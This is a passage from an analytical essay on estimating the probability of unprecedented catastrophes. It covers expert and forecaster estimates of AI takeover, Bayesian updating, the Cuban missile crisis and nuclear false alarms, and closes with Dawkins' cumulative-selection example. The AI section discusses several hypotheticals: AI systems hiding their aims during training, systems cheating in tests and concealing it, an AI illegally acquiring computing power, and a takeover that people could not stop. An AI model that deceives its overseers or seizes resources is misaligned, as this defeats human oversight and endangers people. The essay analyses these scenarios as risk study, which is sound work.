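Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and replied that each figure already assumed that the earlier protections had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. This is a fair defence of the method, but the protections could still share a weakness, like the reactor's pumps. If AI systems learned to hide their aims during ordinary training, the same skill could defeat the better methods and prevent any near miss from being noticed. Raising the failure rates of those two protections to 60 per cent each would triple the estimate to 7.8 per cent. The 2.6 per cent also excludes deliberate misuse of AI, to which he gave a further 8 per cent.

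The result also depends on whether the list contains steps to disaster or steps to safety. If five things must all go wrong to cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 33 per cent. If five things must all go right to prevent one, each with the same probability, the chance of catastrophe is 67 per cent. Harms gives a more extreme example, in which humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. A 99 per cent chance of survival each year implies a 63 per cent chance of extinction over the century.

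*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith, who requires all of his conditions to hold for a catastrophe, with Soares, who thinks any of several could be enough. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that number "much too low". To choose between the two models, we would need to know whether AI systems are safe unless several things fail or dangerous unless several things work. We can't learn this by multiplying probabilities, because it depends on the process that would produce a catastrophe.

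### Asking experts and forecasters

If no single argument is convincing, perhaps many people's judgements will be. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor give these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

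| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and few people changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what others would say. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that later forecasters will copy the published medians.

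AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. Another set of respondents gave a median of 10 per cent for such an outcome resulting specifically from people being unable to control AI. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers about as much as the researchers' knowledge did. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to reply.

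Both polls are old by the standards of AI, and some individual estimates are now much higher. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads ARC and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

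A few days later, Christiano said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the danger over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more exact than the remark, which fits any probability above about 3 per cent, since anything higher is closer in ratio to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Christiano added that the risk would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slowed down.

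If a takeover in the next year would require superintelligence, these figures imply a chance above 30 per cent that superintelligence would take over (a risk above 10 per cent divided by a one in three chance of superintelligence). Most of the dispute is about this implied figure. Constantin reports that Christiano's views had changed partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but they bear much less directly on whether capable systems would seize power. Sienicki and Sienicki note that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the entire pathway.

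### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They accept that analysts can estimate the risk of car accidents from past cases and of asteroid impacts from physics. For AI catastrophe, they argue, there is no suitable reference class and no tested theory, so every estimate is a guess. They say a government that restricts what people may do has to justify this to citizens who disagree, and that it can't do so with a guess. They also suspect that the guesses are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. Carlsmith had a similar worry about himself and his friends.

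Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters' records couldn't show whose guess to trust, even in principle. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their Brier scores would reliably show who was better only after on the order of a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

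This is too pessimistic. So many questions are needed because the forecasters answer different ones, nearly all about fairly common events. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every event also had a true probability below 1 per cent. Checking calibration can also expose large errors quickly. Someone who gives 1 per cent to each of 500 independent events that are really one-in-a-million chances should expect five of them to happen, and will almost certainly see none. The remaining difficulty is finding several hundred questions that resemble AI catastrophe closely enough for the record to be relevant, which is the reference class problem again.

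The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that if nobody knows the risk, nobody knows that it is small enough to ignore. A government that decides not to restrict AI is also acting on some view of the danger, even if it never states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom, and they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Such policies are sensible, but a government that adopted only those would be rejecting every other precaution as if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but that is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation and needs the same kind of support as any estimate of that risk.

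Some decisions hardly depend on which estimate is right. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, applied to 8 billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths, which seems enough to justify spending a good deal on AI safety research. But the decision whether to halt AI development could easily depend on whether the risk is 0.38 per cent or 10 per cent, because a halt would have very large drawbacks of its own.

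### When rival theories fit the same record

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe may not converge as evidence comes in. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would arrive at roughly the same value from the evidence. The odds of an asteroid impact are canonical because every new observation narrows the possible orbits, whatever the astronomer believed beforehand.

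The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, while Yudkowsky compares it to an approaching asteroid. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally likely under both views, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and both sides' beliefs barely change.

Years without an AI catastrophe can be weak evidence about the risk. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in each of the next ten years is 1 per cent under a pessimistic theory and 0.01 per cent under an optimistic one. The Bayes factor for one quiet year is 0.99 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.99, and for ten quiet years it is about 0.905. Someone who began with even odds between the theories would still give the pessimistic one a probability of 47.5 per cent after those ten years, and it would take more than 230 quiet years to change the odds by a factor of ten. If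 the pessimistic theory implies no danger until AI surpasses people, the quiet years before then have a Bayes factor of exactly 1.

Bolder forecasts are easier to test. If developers race ahead for three years and no takeover happens, that outcome will have been about twice as likely under a theory that made takeover almost impossible as under Christiano's 50% forecast (a Bayes factor of about 2). Someone who started with even odds between the two should then give Christiano's forecast a probability of one in three.

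Years without a catastrophe are also only part of the evidence. The essay argues that both theories predict the whole record of AI development so far, so nothing in that record can favor one over the other. This argument works only if both endings are plausible given what we know about AI, because anyone can invent a theory that fits every past observation and then add an implausible ending. For example, one could combine everything astronomers know with the claim that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow. No observation made before tomorrow would count against this theory, but we dismiss it because nothing we know about the Earth's rotation would produce that ending. The way current AI systems behave is some evidence about whether both of the essay's endings are plausible.

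The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote that existing AI models are nice and friendly, which would suggest that training AI systems to please people makes them safe. Harms disagrees, pointing to Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, xAI's Grok, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became sycophantic after training on human approval. Bentham's Bulldog then shifted position slightly, conceding in a private exchange that early models had been harmless more because they couldn't act independently than because they were nice.

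If the two sides could agree on what each theory predicts, a few tests would do more than centuries of quiet. Suppose that systems should cheat and conceal it in a certain kind of test 60 per cent of the time under the pessimistic theory and 20 per cent under the optimistic one. Each instance of concealed cheating then has a Bayes factor of 3, and five independent instances have one of 243. Take two people who give the pessimistic theory probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and who both think it implies a 60 per cent chance of eventual catastrophe, against 2 per cent for the other theory:

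| Evidence | First person's estimate | Second person's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 48% | 14% |
| Ten quiet years | 47% | 13% |
| Five instances of concealed cheating | 60% | 59% |

The second row assumes that the remaining danger under each theory hasn't changed. In the third row, the two people nearly agree, though they started far apart. Five tests in which the systems behaved well would also bring their estimates closer together, but at a lower figure.

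In practice people often disagree about the likelihoods too. Harms says that even if all the tests looked fine, he would not believe that today's language models were aligned with human values. But someone who counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger must count good behaviour as at least slight evidence of safety, even if a clever system might behave well only because it is being tested. If good behaviour has a probability of 99 per cent under the optimistic theory and 95 per cent under the pessimistic one, bad behaviour has a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of danger. Good behaviour has a factor of 0.96, which is just below 1 and so slightly favours safety.

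The essay describes a harder case, in which the same event leads people to revise their estimates in opposite directions. Suppose an AI model discovers many unknown security flaws in widely used software. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it. Another thinks the warning will push governments to regulate in time, and becomes more hopeful. Both reactions can be rational, but they lead to different predictions. If two years pass without new regulation, the second person should become less hopeful.

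The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree beforehand on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own. They would also agree on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates. Such an event is also easier to define than the catastrophe. However much time had passed, no one could confirm that humanity had permanently lost its potential, because it might still recover later.

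### Ranges and conditional forecasts

Unlike a single number, a range shows that an estimate is uncertain. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI but prefers to present a whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. Bates warns that averages mislead when someone multiplies several very uncertain probabilities.

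A small example shows what can happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step independently has a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, with equal chances of each. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |

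The average risk is 12.5 per cent, although in seven of the eight cases the risk is no more than 8.1 per cent. Bates is right that the average describes none of these cases well, and the table also shows how valuable it would be to learn which case is real. But someone who has to decide before learning that should use the average, for the same reason that the expected number of meltdowns depends on the mean rate and not the median. A range helps with that decision only if it comes with some idea of how likely its different parts are.

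Ranges also can't correct a bad model. Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on the best way to model risks from AI, although the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act asks developers to use "state of the art" methods. One of the two proposals they compare uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. These networks can represent a shared cause that would make several protections fail together, and analysts can update them as test results arrive. The experts who supply the numbers still have to be well calibrated.

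Forecasts about AI often mix the danger of the technology with a guess about whether people will respond to it, whereas the odds of an asteroid impact normally assume that nobody will deflect the asteroid. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem by estimating the risk separately for each response. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent if companies race ahead and 10 per cent if governments slow them down. A forecaster who is sure of a race would say 50 per cent, and one who gives a slowdown a 75 per cent chance would say 20 per cent, even though they agree about the danger of each course. Bentham's Bulldog's 10 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligence likewise includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms objects that this makes the total risk look reassuring, even though a ban depends on people being worried enough to act.

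Christiano's 50/50 estimate is a conditional forecast, which makes it more useful to a government than a single overall figure. But it needs to be paired with an estimate for slower development, and the difference between the two may not equal the benefit of slowing down. Governments might step in only after a frightening accident, when the risk could be higher than if they had slowed development earlier. A forecaster should therefore say what would cause the slowdown and when it would happen.

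## The Cuban missile crisis: how likely was nuclear war?

Unlike forecasters of an AI catastrophe, who have no past crisis of that kind to study, historians of the Cuban missile crisis have tapes, orders and letters from a month when nuclear war seemed close. But the crisis had only one outcome. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. American spy planes photographed them, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. To judge how likely war was, we have to work out how it could have started and what stopped it.

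### What the participants thought

Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who published the remark in 1965, after Kennedy's death. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares this with his advisers' views. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared he might not live to see another Saturday. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

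They may not all have meant the same thing by "war", which could be some fighting around Cuba, the use of one nuclear weapon or the destruction of both countries. Someone who thought a clash quite likely, but a nuclear exchange very unlikely, could agree with both Kennedy and Dillon. The participants also had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down, as Hellman points out. And Dillon was speaking in 1987, when he had known for 25 years that the crisis ended well.

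The peaceful ending is only weak evidence for Bundy's estimate of a 1 per cent chance of war over an estimate of 40 per cent. Peace had a probability of 99 per cent under Bundy's estimate and 60 per cent under the other, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.65 in Bundy's favour.

Kennedy's guess looks better supported than it is because it has been repeated. A 2007 Harvard Gazette article attributes the same range, between one in three and even, to historians judging in hindsight. It also reports that historians disagree about whether luck or Kennedy's skill kept the peace; Sorensen firmly believed it was skill.

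### Three dangerous incidents on one Saturday

On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, had told his officers not to fire without his command. His deputies couldn't reach him in the few minutes they had, and fired anyway. McNamara wanted to attack the missile site at dawn, but Kennedy held back. An attack could have killed Soviet soldiers and led to the invasion that American generals had been urging for more than a week.

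The Americans did not realise that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a course handout by Hellman, quotes a history based on Soviet archives. Moscow had sent 36 nuclear warheads of about 12 kilotons each for cruise missiles, and 12 smaller ones for battlefield rockets, which alone could have destroyed an American beachhead.

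It is less clear whether Pliyev would have used them. In September the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order allowing him to do so if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow, but the minister never signed it. Shortly before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet leadership considered giving Pliyev this authority, then sent orders ruling out any use of nuclear weapons. The documents are therefore evidence against an authorised launch. But Pliyev and some of his officers could almost certainly have fired the weapons without permission, and the loss of Anderson's plane is evidence that Soviet officers under pressure sometimes fired without permission.

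The same day, American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges near Soviet submarines to make them surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow only after the crisis began, and the crews may never have received the message. The Americans didn't know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On one of them, B-59, the temperature had risen above 49°C, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have started.

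Accounts of what happened next contradict each other. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) summarises two. In one, from a 2002 Russian book, Savitsky ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. In the other, published in 2007, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine never came close to firing. Much of the evidence comes from what crew members remembered decades later.

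Suppose a historian thinks the two accounts equally likely, and puts the chance of a launch at 30 per cent if the first is right and 1 per cent if the second is. The historian's overall estimate is then 15.5 per cent. A newly discovered logbook could move that estimate close to 30 per cent or close to 1 per cent. Even a launch would not have made full-scale war certain, because Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond to the loss of a destroyer.

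In the third incident, another U-2, flying from Alaska, got lost and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the State Department's intelligence chief feared that Moscow would mistake the flight for a last check of targets before an attack. Hellman adds that someone might have fired nuclear air-to-air missiles.

Dobbs (2008) argues that the real danger came from events like these, which neither leader intended. Other facts unknown at the time are reassuring. The Soviet missile ships turned around on 23 October, the day before American officials believed they had watched them turn back from the blockade. Kennedy had also spent more than a week exploring the removal of American missiles from Turkey, which Khrushchev demanded in exchange for removing the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

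Hellman estimates the risk of full-scale nuclear war during the crisis at more than 10 per cent, mainly because of the submarines. He invites readers to form their own estimate from a list of eleven facts, nearly all of them alarming. Many readers would probably arrive at a lower number if the list also included Moscow's order against using nuclear weapons and the early return of the ships.

### What makes a "what if" testable

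A historical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can rerun October 1962, but some counterfactuals are much easier to check than others. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin favour those that change as little of the known history as possible, rely on well-supported causes and have further testable implications.

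"What if Kennedy had ordered the dawn attack on the anti-aircraft site?" does well by these standards. The change is small, because his advisers were recommending the attack. The mechanism is known, because the aircraft were available and Soviet soldiers were at the site. Historians can also trace some of the consequences from American invasion plans, Pliyev's orders and the locations of the warheads. "What if Khrushchev had been a more cautious man?" is a poor question by the same standards, because a more cautious Khrushchev might never have sent the missiles, in which case there would have been no crisis.

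Even a good counterfactual becomes less certain with each step. Tapes record what Kennedy's advisers said about an attack, and Soviet files contain the orders in force that day. No document records how Khrushchev would have responded to several hundred dead Soviet soldiers, because he never had to decide. The evidence is therefore weakest for the last steps towards war, which matter most for the probability of a nuclear exchange.

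*Facing Nuclear War* (2023), whose lead author is the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, concludes from counterfactual analysis that the risks of unintended and runaway escalation were higher than people generally assume. Lebow had earlier helped show how this kind of analysis can mislead.

### Why a detailed scenario seems more likely

Tetlock and Lebow (2001; online 2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about the past. Experts who were strongly committed to general laws of history and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that an event they could already explain had nearly gone another way. For example, an expert who believes that nuclear weapons reliably deter war can already explain why the 1962 crisis did not lead to war, and has little reason to take the B-59 incident seriously.

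In an experiment on the missile crisis, experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points in October. One group judged all the violent endings together. The other group divided them into six kinds and judged each kind separately. The kinds differed in whether the fighting stayed near Cuba, whether it killed at least 100 people and, if it did, whether it involved nuclear weapons.

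A peaceful ending and a more violent one are the only possibilities, so their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. In the first group the total was only slightly higher than that. When the experts judged the six violent endings one by one, the total was well above 100 per cent. Here are some invented figures for a single day that show the problem:

| Ending | One question about violence | Six questions about violence |
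|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 70% | 70% |
| Near Cuba, fewer than 100 dead | | 12% |
| Near Cuba, 100 or more dead, conventional | | 10% |
| Near Cuba, 100 or more dead, nuclear | | 5% |
| Wider, fewer than 100 dead | | 7% |
| Wider, 100 or more dead, conventional | | 8% |
| Wider, 100 or more dead, nuclear | | 3% |
| All violent endings | 30% | 45% |
| Total | 100% | 115% |

None of the six figures looks unreasonable by itself. Each question makes the expert think of a particular way the crisis could have turned violent, and the expert gives it some probability without taking enough away from the others. Dividing every figure by 1.15 would bring the total to 100 per cent and lower the chance of peace to 61 per cent, but it wouldn't show whether the expert had overlooked real dangers at first or exaggerated them later. Tetlock and Lebow found the exercise useful because many experts surprised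 themselves when they worked through a scenario. They also warned that experts who put more effort into exploring such scenarios were more likely to give too much probability to too many of them.

Hindsight bias is the opposite error, in which people who know how something ended tend to think that ending was more likely than it seemed beforehand. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to rate the ending it had heard as more probable, even when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know it. Someone who learns about the missile crisis already knows that Khrushchev withdrew, so Khrushchev's earlier caution looks like a sign that he was always going to withdraw.

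Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why peace lasted and how it could have failed, then adjusting the answers until they are consistent. This should reduce both errors, although two careful historians could still reach quite different estimates.

### From one crisis to a yearly risk

Hellman used the crisis to estimate the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war that begins with a confrontation over Cuba. His Stanford handout sets out the calculation in four steps, much like one path through a reactor's event tree:

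| Step | Basis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three such events in 50 years | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | One of the three did | 1 in 3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Participants' estimates | 10–50% |
| Full-scale war follows | Judgement | 10–50% |
| All four | | 0.02–0.5% a year |

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, which led to the crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and later American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. The result implies a risk of 1.5 to 32 per cent over 78 years, roughly an American lifetime. Hellman considers this estimate a lower bound, because a nuclear war could also begin somewhere else.

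Multiplied together, the first two steps give only the observed rate of one crisis in 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. If Hellman had found ten possible triggers instead of three, the chance that a trigger became a crisis would have been one in ten instead of one in three, and the product would be the same. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one event in 50 years is compatible with any constant rate between about 0.05 and 11 per cent a year. Hellman's final range does not include this uncertainty.

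Hellman started with a range of 1 to 50 per cent for the third step. He raised the bottom to 10 per cent because Bundy and Dillon had not known about the torpedoes or the battlefield weapons. Using Bundy's 1 per cent instead would lower the bottom of the final range from 0.02 to 0.002 per cent a year. Kennedy may have meant full-scale war when he gave his odds. If so, the fourth step is unnecessary and the final range becomes 0.2 to 1 per cent a year.

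By 2022 Hellman had made a broader estimate, of the risk of major nuclear war from any cause. He put it at about 1 per cent a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, meaning somewhere between a third of 1 per cent and 3 per cent. He ruled out 10 per cent because the chance of getting through 60 years without a war would then have been only one in 400. He ruled out 0.1 per cent because it would mean lasting about 1,000 years on average, and he thought it imprudent to expect to survive the ten to twenty crises as bad as 1962 that would occur in that time.

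The argument against 10 per cent a year is sound, but the one against 0.1 per cent is weaker. If a crisis like 1962 comes once every 60 years and has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the risk is 0.17 per cent a year, which is much closer to 0.1 than to 1. Each crisis would need a 60 per cent chance of ending in war for such crises alone to produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, and that is above Kennedy's highest figure. Much of Hellman's 1 per cent must therefore come from other causes or from a chance of war in each crisis that is well above 10 per cent.

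### False alarms

War could also start by mistake if one side wrongly believes that missiles are on their way and launches its own. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model this kind of war between the United States and Russia. In the fault tree, war starts only if a false alarm looks convincing, officers pass it up to a leader, and the leader decides to launch before the supposed missiles arrive.

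Some of the inputs come from records. Between 1977 and 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to examine possible signs of a missile attack. In each of those years, either none or two of these alarms led to a higher-level conference. For the chance of a crisis, Barrett and colleagues used a range of 0 to 6 per cent a year, with Hellman's 2 per cent as the most likely value, and they assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They then drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges and calculated the yearly risk for each set:

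| Assumption about calm periods | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might act on a false alarm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders would never act on one | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

The second row counts only crises, which take up an average of about 14 hours a year on these assumptions. Dividing its mean of 1 per cent by the average rate of 2.7 crises per century gives roughly 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis. This is close to Kennedy's odds for the whole crisis, although it covers only one way that war could begin.

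No leader has launched missiles because of a false alarm, so counting launches can't give the probability of that decision. Barrett and colleagues used the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule of succession. They knew of one alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket. With one such alarm and no launch, the rule gives a 1/3 chance that the next one leads to a launch. The model covers 37 years, so the annual probability is 1/37 multiplied by 1/3, or 0.9 per cent. The full model is much more detailed, but its median is the same.

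The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior. Someone who thought a leader in calm times would launch on one such alarm in 100 would get a risk of about one in 3,700 a year from the same record. Choosing between 1/3 and 1/100 requires a view of how leaders behave with a few minutes to decide, and the warning system's records contain very little evidence about that.

Barrett and colleagues checked their estimate against 37 years without a mistaken launch. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, that record rules out only a yearly risk above 8 per cent, so it is a very weak test. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's 1 per cent. That agreement offers only limited reassurance, because they took their crisis rate partly from him and his figure covers every kind of nuclear war, not just mistaken launches.

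Baum and colleagues later tried to identify all the ways a nuclear war could start. They described 14 scenarios and collected 60 historical incidents, but declined to calculate a probability because it would have required too much guesswork. To estimate one from the incidents, they would have needed to know how close each came to war. They compare two studies, one arguing that many incidents came quite close and the other that none has since the Second World War.

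### Does a near miss show danger or working safeguards?

Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* says the close calls of 1962 are arguably evidence of the risk that deterrence will fail. But in every close call, something also prevented a war. The yearly risk of war is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a war. Discovering another incident raises the estimated number of near misses but, because the incident ended peacefully, lowers the estimated chance that one becomes a war.

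The table below applies the rule of succession to 60 years without a nuclear war:

| Near misses in 60 years | Chance that the next one leads to war | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 1 in 62 | 1.6% |

Increasing the number of near misses sixtyfold raises the estimate less than threefold. Barrett and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their model. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the calculated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the alarms did, because there were also fewer cases of officers handling an alarm correctly. A longer list of incidents therefore does little to establish the probability of war unless historians also know how close each incident came to it.

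To estimate how likely war was, we need to know what stopped each incident from escalating and whether it would probably work again. Soviet officers shot down Anderson's plane despite the rule against firing without Pliyev's command, and Kennedy's restraint then prevented an American attack. The incident is evidence that the rule was weak. It is also some evidence that Kennedy would have shown restraint again, but not that other leaders would have, and several of his advisers wanted to respond with force. If the more dramatic account of the submarine B-59 is true, whether it launched a nuclear torpedo may have depended on which officers were on board, which is a poor safeguard.

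Safeguards that work in peacetime may also fail together in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for a confident warning. In a crisis, intelligence might already suggest that an attack was likely, so a single faulty satellite or radar signal could supply the second sign. Leaders would probably also find the warning more believable. Near misses in quiet years are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in another crisis like that of October 1962.

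The comparison with reactors has limits. In a later chapter, Hellman points out that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises range from mild to extreme and experts often can't agree on which of two crises was worse. People may also learn from a crisis. Hellman considered this when he estimated how often a trigger leads to a crisis, but he left his figure at one in three because he thought the two later triggers were signs that governments had not learned enough.

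### Recent estimates

The largest survey of experts on nuclear risk, published by Open Nuclear Network (2024), included 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on its two questionnaires. The experts' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2045 was 5 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. Spread evenly over 21 years, these probabilities come to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. A summary from the Belfer Center gives the same 5 per cent but appears to describe the same survey, so it isn't independent evidence.

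Both medians are within the wider range from Hellman's four-step calculation but well below his figure of 1 per cent a year, which would mean a 19 per cent chance of a major nuclear war over the same period. The experts may have allowed for changes since the Cold War that the models leave out, or they may have found it hard to imagine something that had not happened in their lifetimes.

In a pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at how closely skilled forecasters and subject experts agree on the chances of nuclear use and later escalation. It treated their disagreement as one indication of how uncertain the forecasts are. Agreement would be less informative, because people who have read the same histories of 1962 may share the same mistakes.

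A 2026 United Nations survey found much more alarm, but about a broader danger that included conventional wars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within seven years. The figure is the share of respondents who held this expectation, not the probability of such a war.

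*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan and Russia's war in Ukraine alongside the missile crisis. According to Bunn, American agencies in 2022 estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Because the forecast was conditional, the absence of nuclear use counts against it only if a counteroffensive did threaten Crimea.

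In October 2022 Hellman compared the danger to playing Russian roulette once for every year that the war in Ukraine continued, a risk of about 17 per cent a year. The war went on for at least three more years without a nuclear attack. If Hellman was right, the chance of three years without an attack was about 58 per cent, so those years are only slight evidence that his estimate was too high.

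## Re-running evolution: was a historical outcome a fluke?

Biologists can freeze bacteria, thaw them years later and let them evolve again, so they can test some claims about what would have happened if history had started over. Historians can't do this with the missile crisis. These tests bear on an old dispute over whether living things are the predictable result of natural selection or the product of a long series of accidents. People often call an outcome a fluke just because its exact history looks extremely unlikely, but that is a bad reason because almost any outcome's exact history looks unlikely.

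### Why every long history looks impossible

A pack of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. Every thorough shuffle therefore produces an order that had a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, which is no reason to suspect cheating. Detailed histories are improbable in the same way. If someone lists 100 independent events in the ancestry of a species and gives each an even chance, the probability that all of them happened is about 1 in 10³⁰, whether the species is a beetle or a human.

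A tiny probability becomes informative when another process would have made the same outcome much more likely. A pack in perfect order, suit by suit, is as improbable under a fair shuffle as any particular jumbled order. But it is quite likely if nobody shuffled the pack, so the Bayes factor strongly favours that explanation.

The answer also depends on how broadly the outcome is defined. The chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is a heart is 1 in 4, even though any particular order of the whole deck is extremely improbable. Likewise, evolution was far less likely to produce the exact human genome than to produce some animal able to build a telescope.

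### Cumulative selection

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, to show how much an outcome's probability depends on the process that produces it. The line has 28 characters, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space. A single random draw has one chance in 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, of producing it. A computer making a billion draws a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years on average.

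Dawkins wrote a program that began with a random string and copied it many times with occasional errors. It then picked the copy closest to a target phrase and repeated the process with that copy. In three runs it reached the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

A simpler program makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that in each round it keeps every correct character and redraws every wrong one. After n rounds, the chance that the whole phrase is correct is

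(1 − (26/27)^n)^28

which passes one half at the 99th round. The program is running 28 small searches at once, each among 27 options, and it never loses what it has found. A single random draw has to succeed in all 28 searches at the same moment.

Both programs leave out a good deal. They have a target, as Dawkins acknowledged, whereas natural selection favours only what helps an organism survive and reproduce now. They also reward every correct letter immediately, and a real mutation may be useless until others are in place. The search gets much harder if letters count only in complete groups:

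| Letters that must be right together to count | Average random attempts needed for one group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 729 |
| 4 | 531,441 |
| 7 | About 10 billion |
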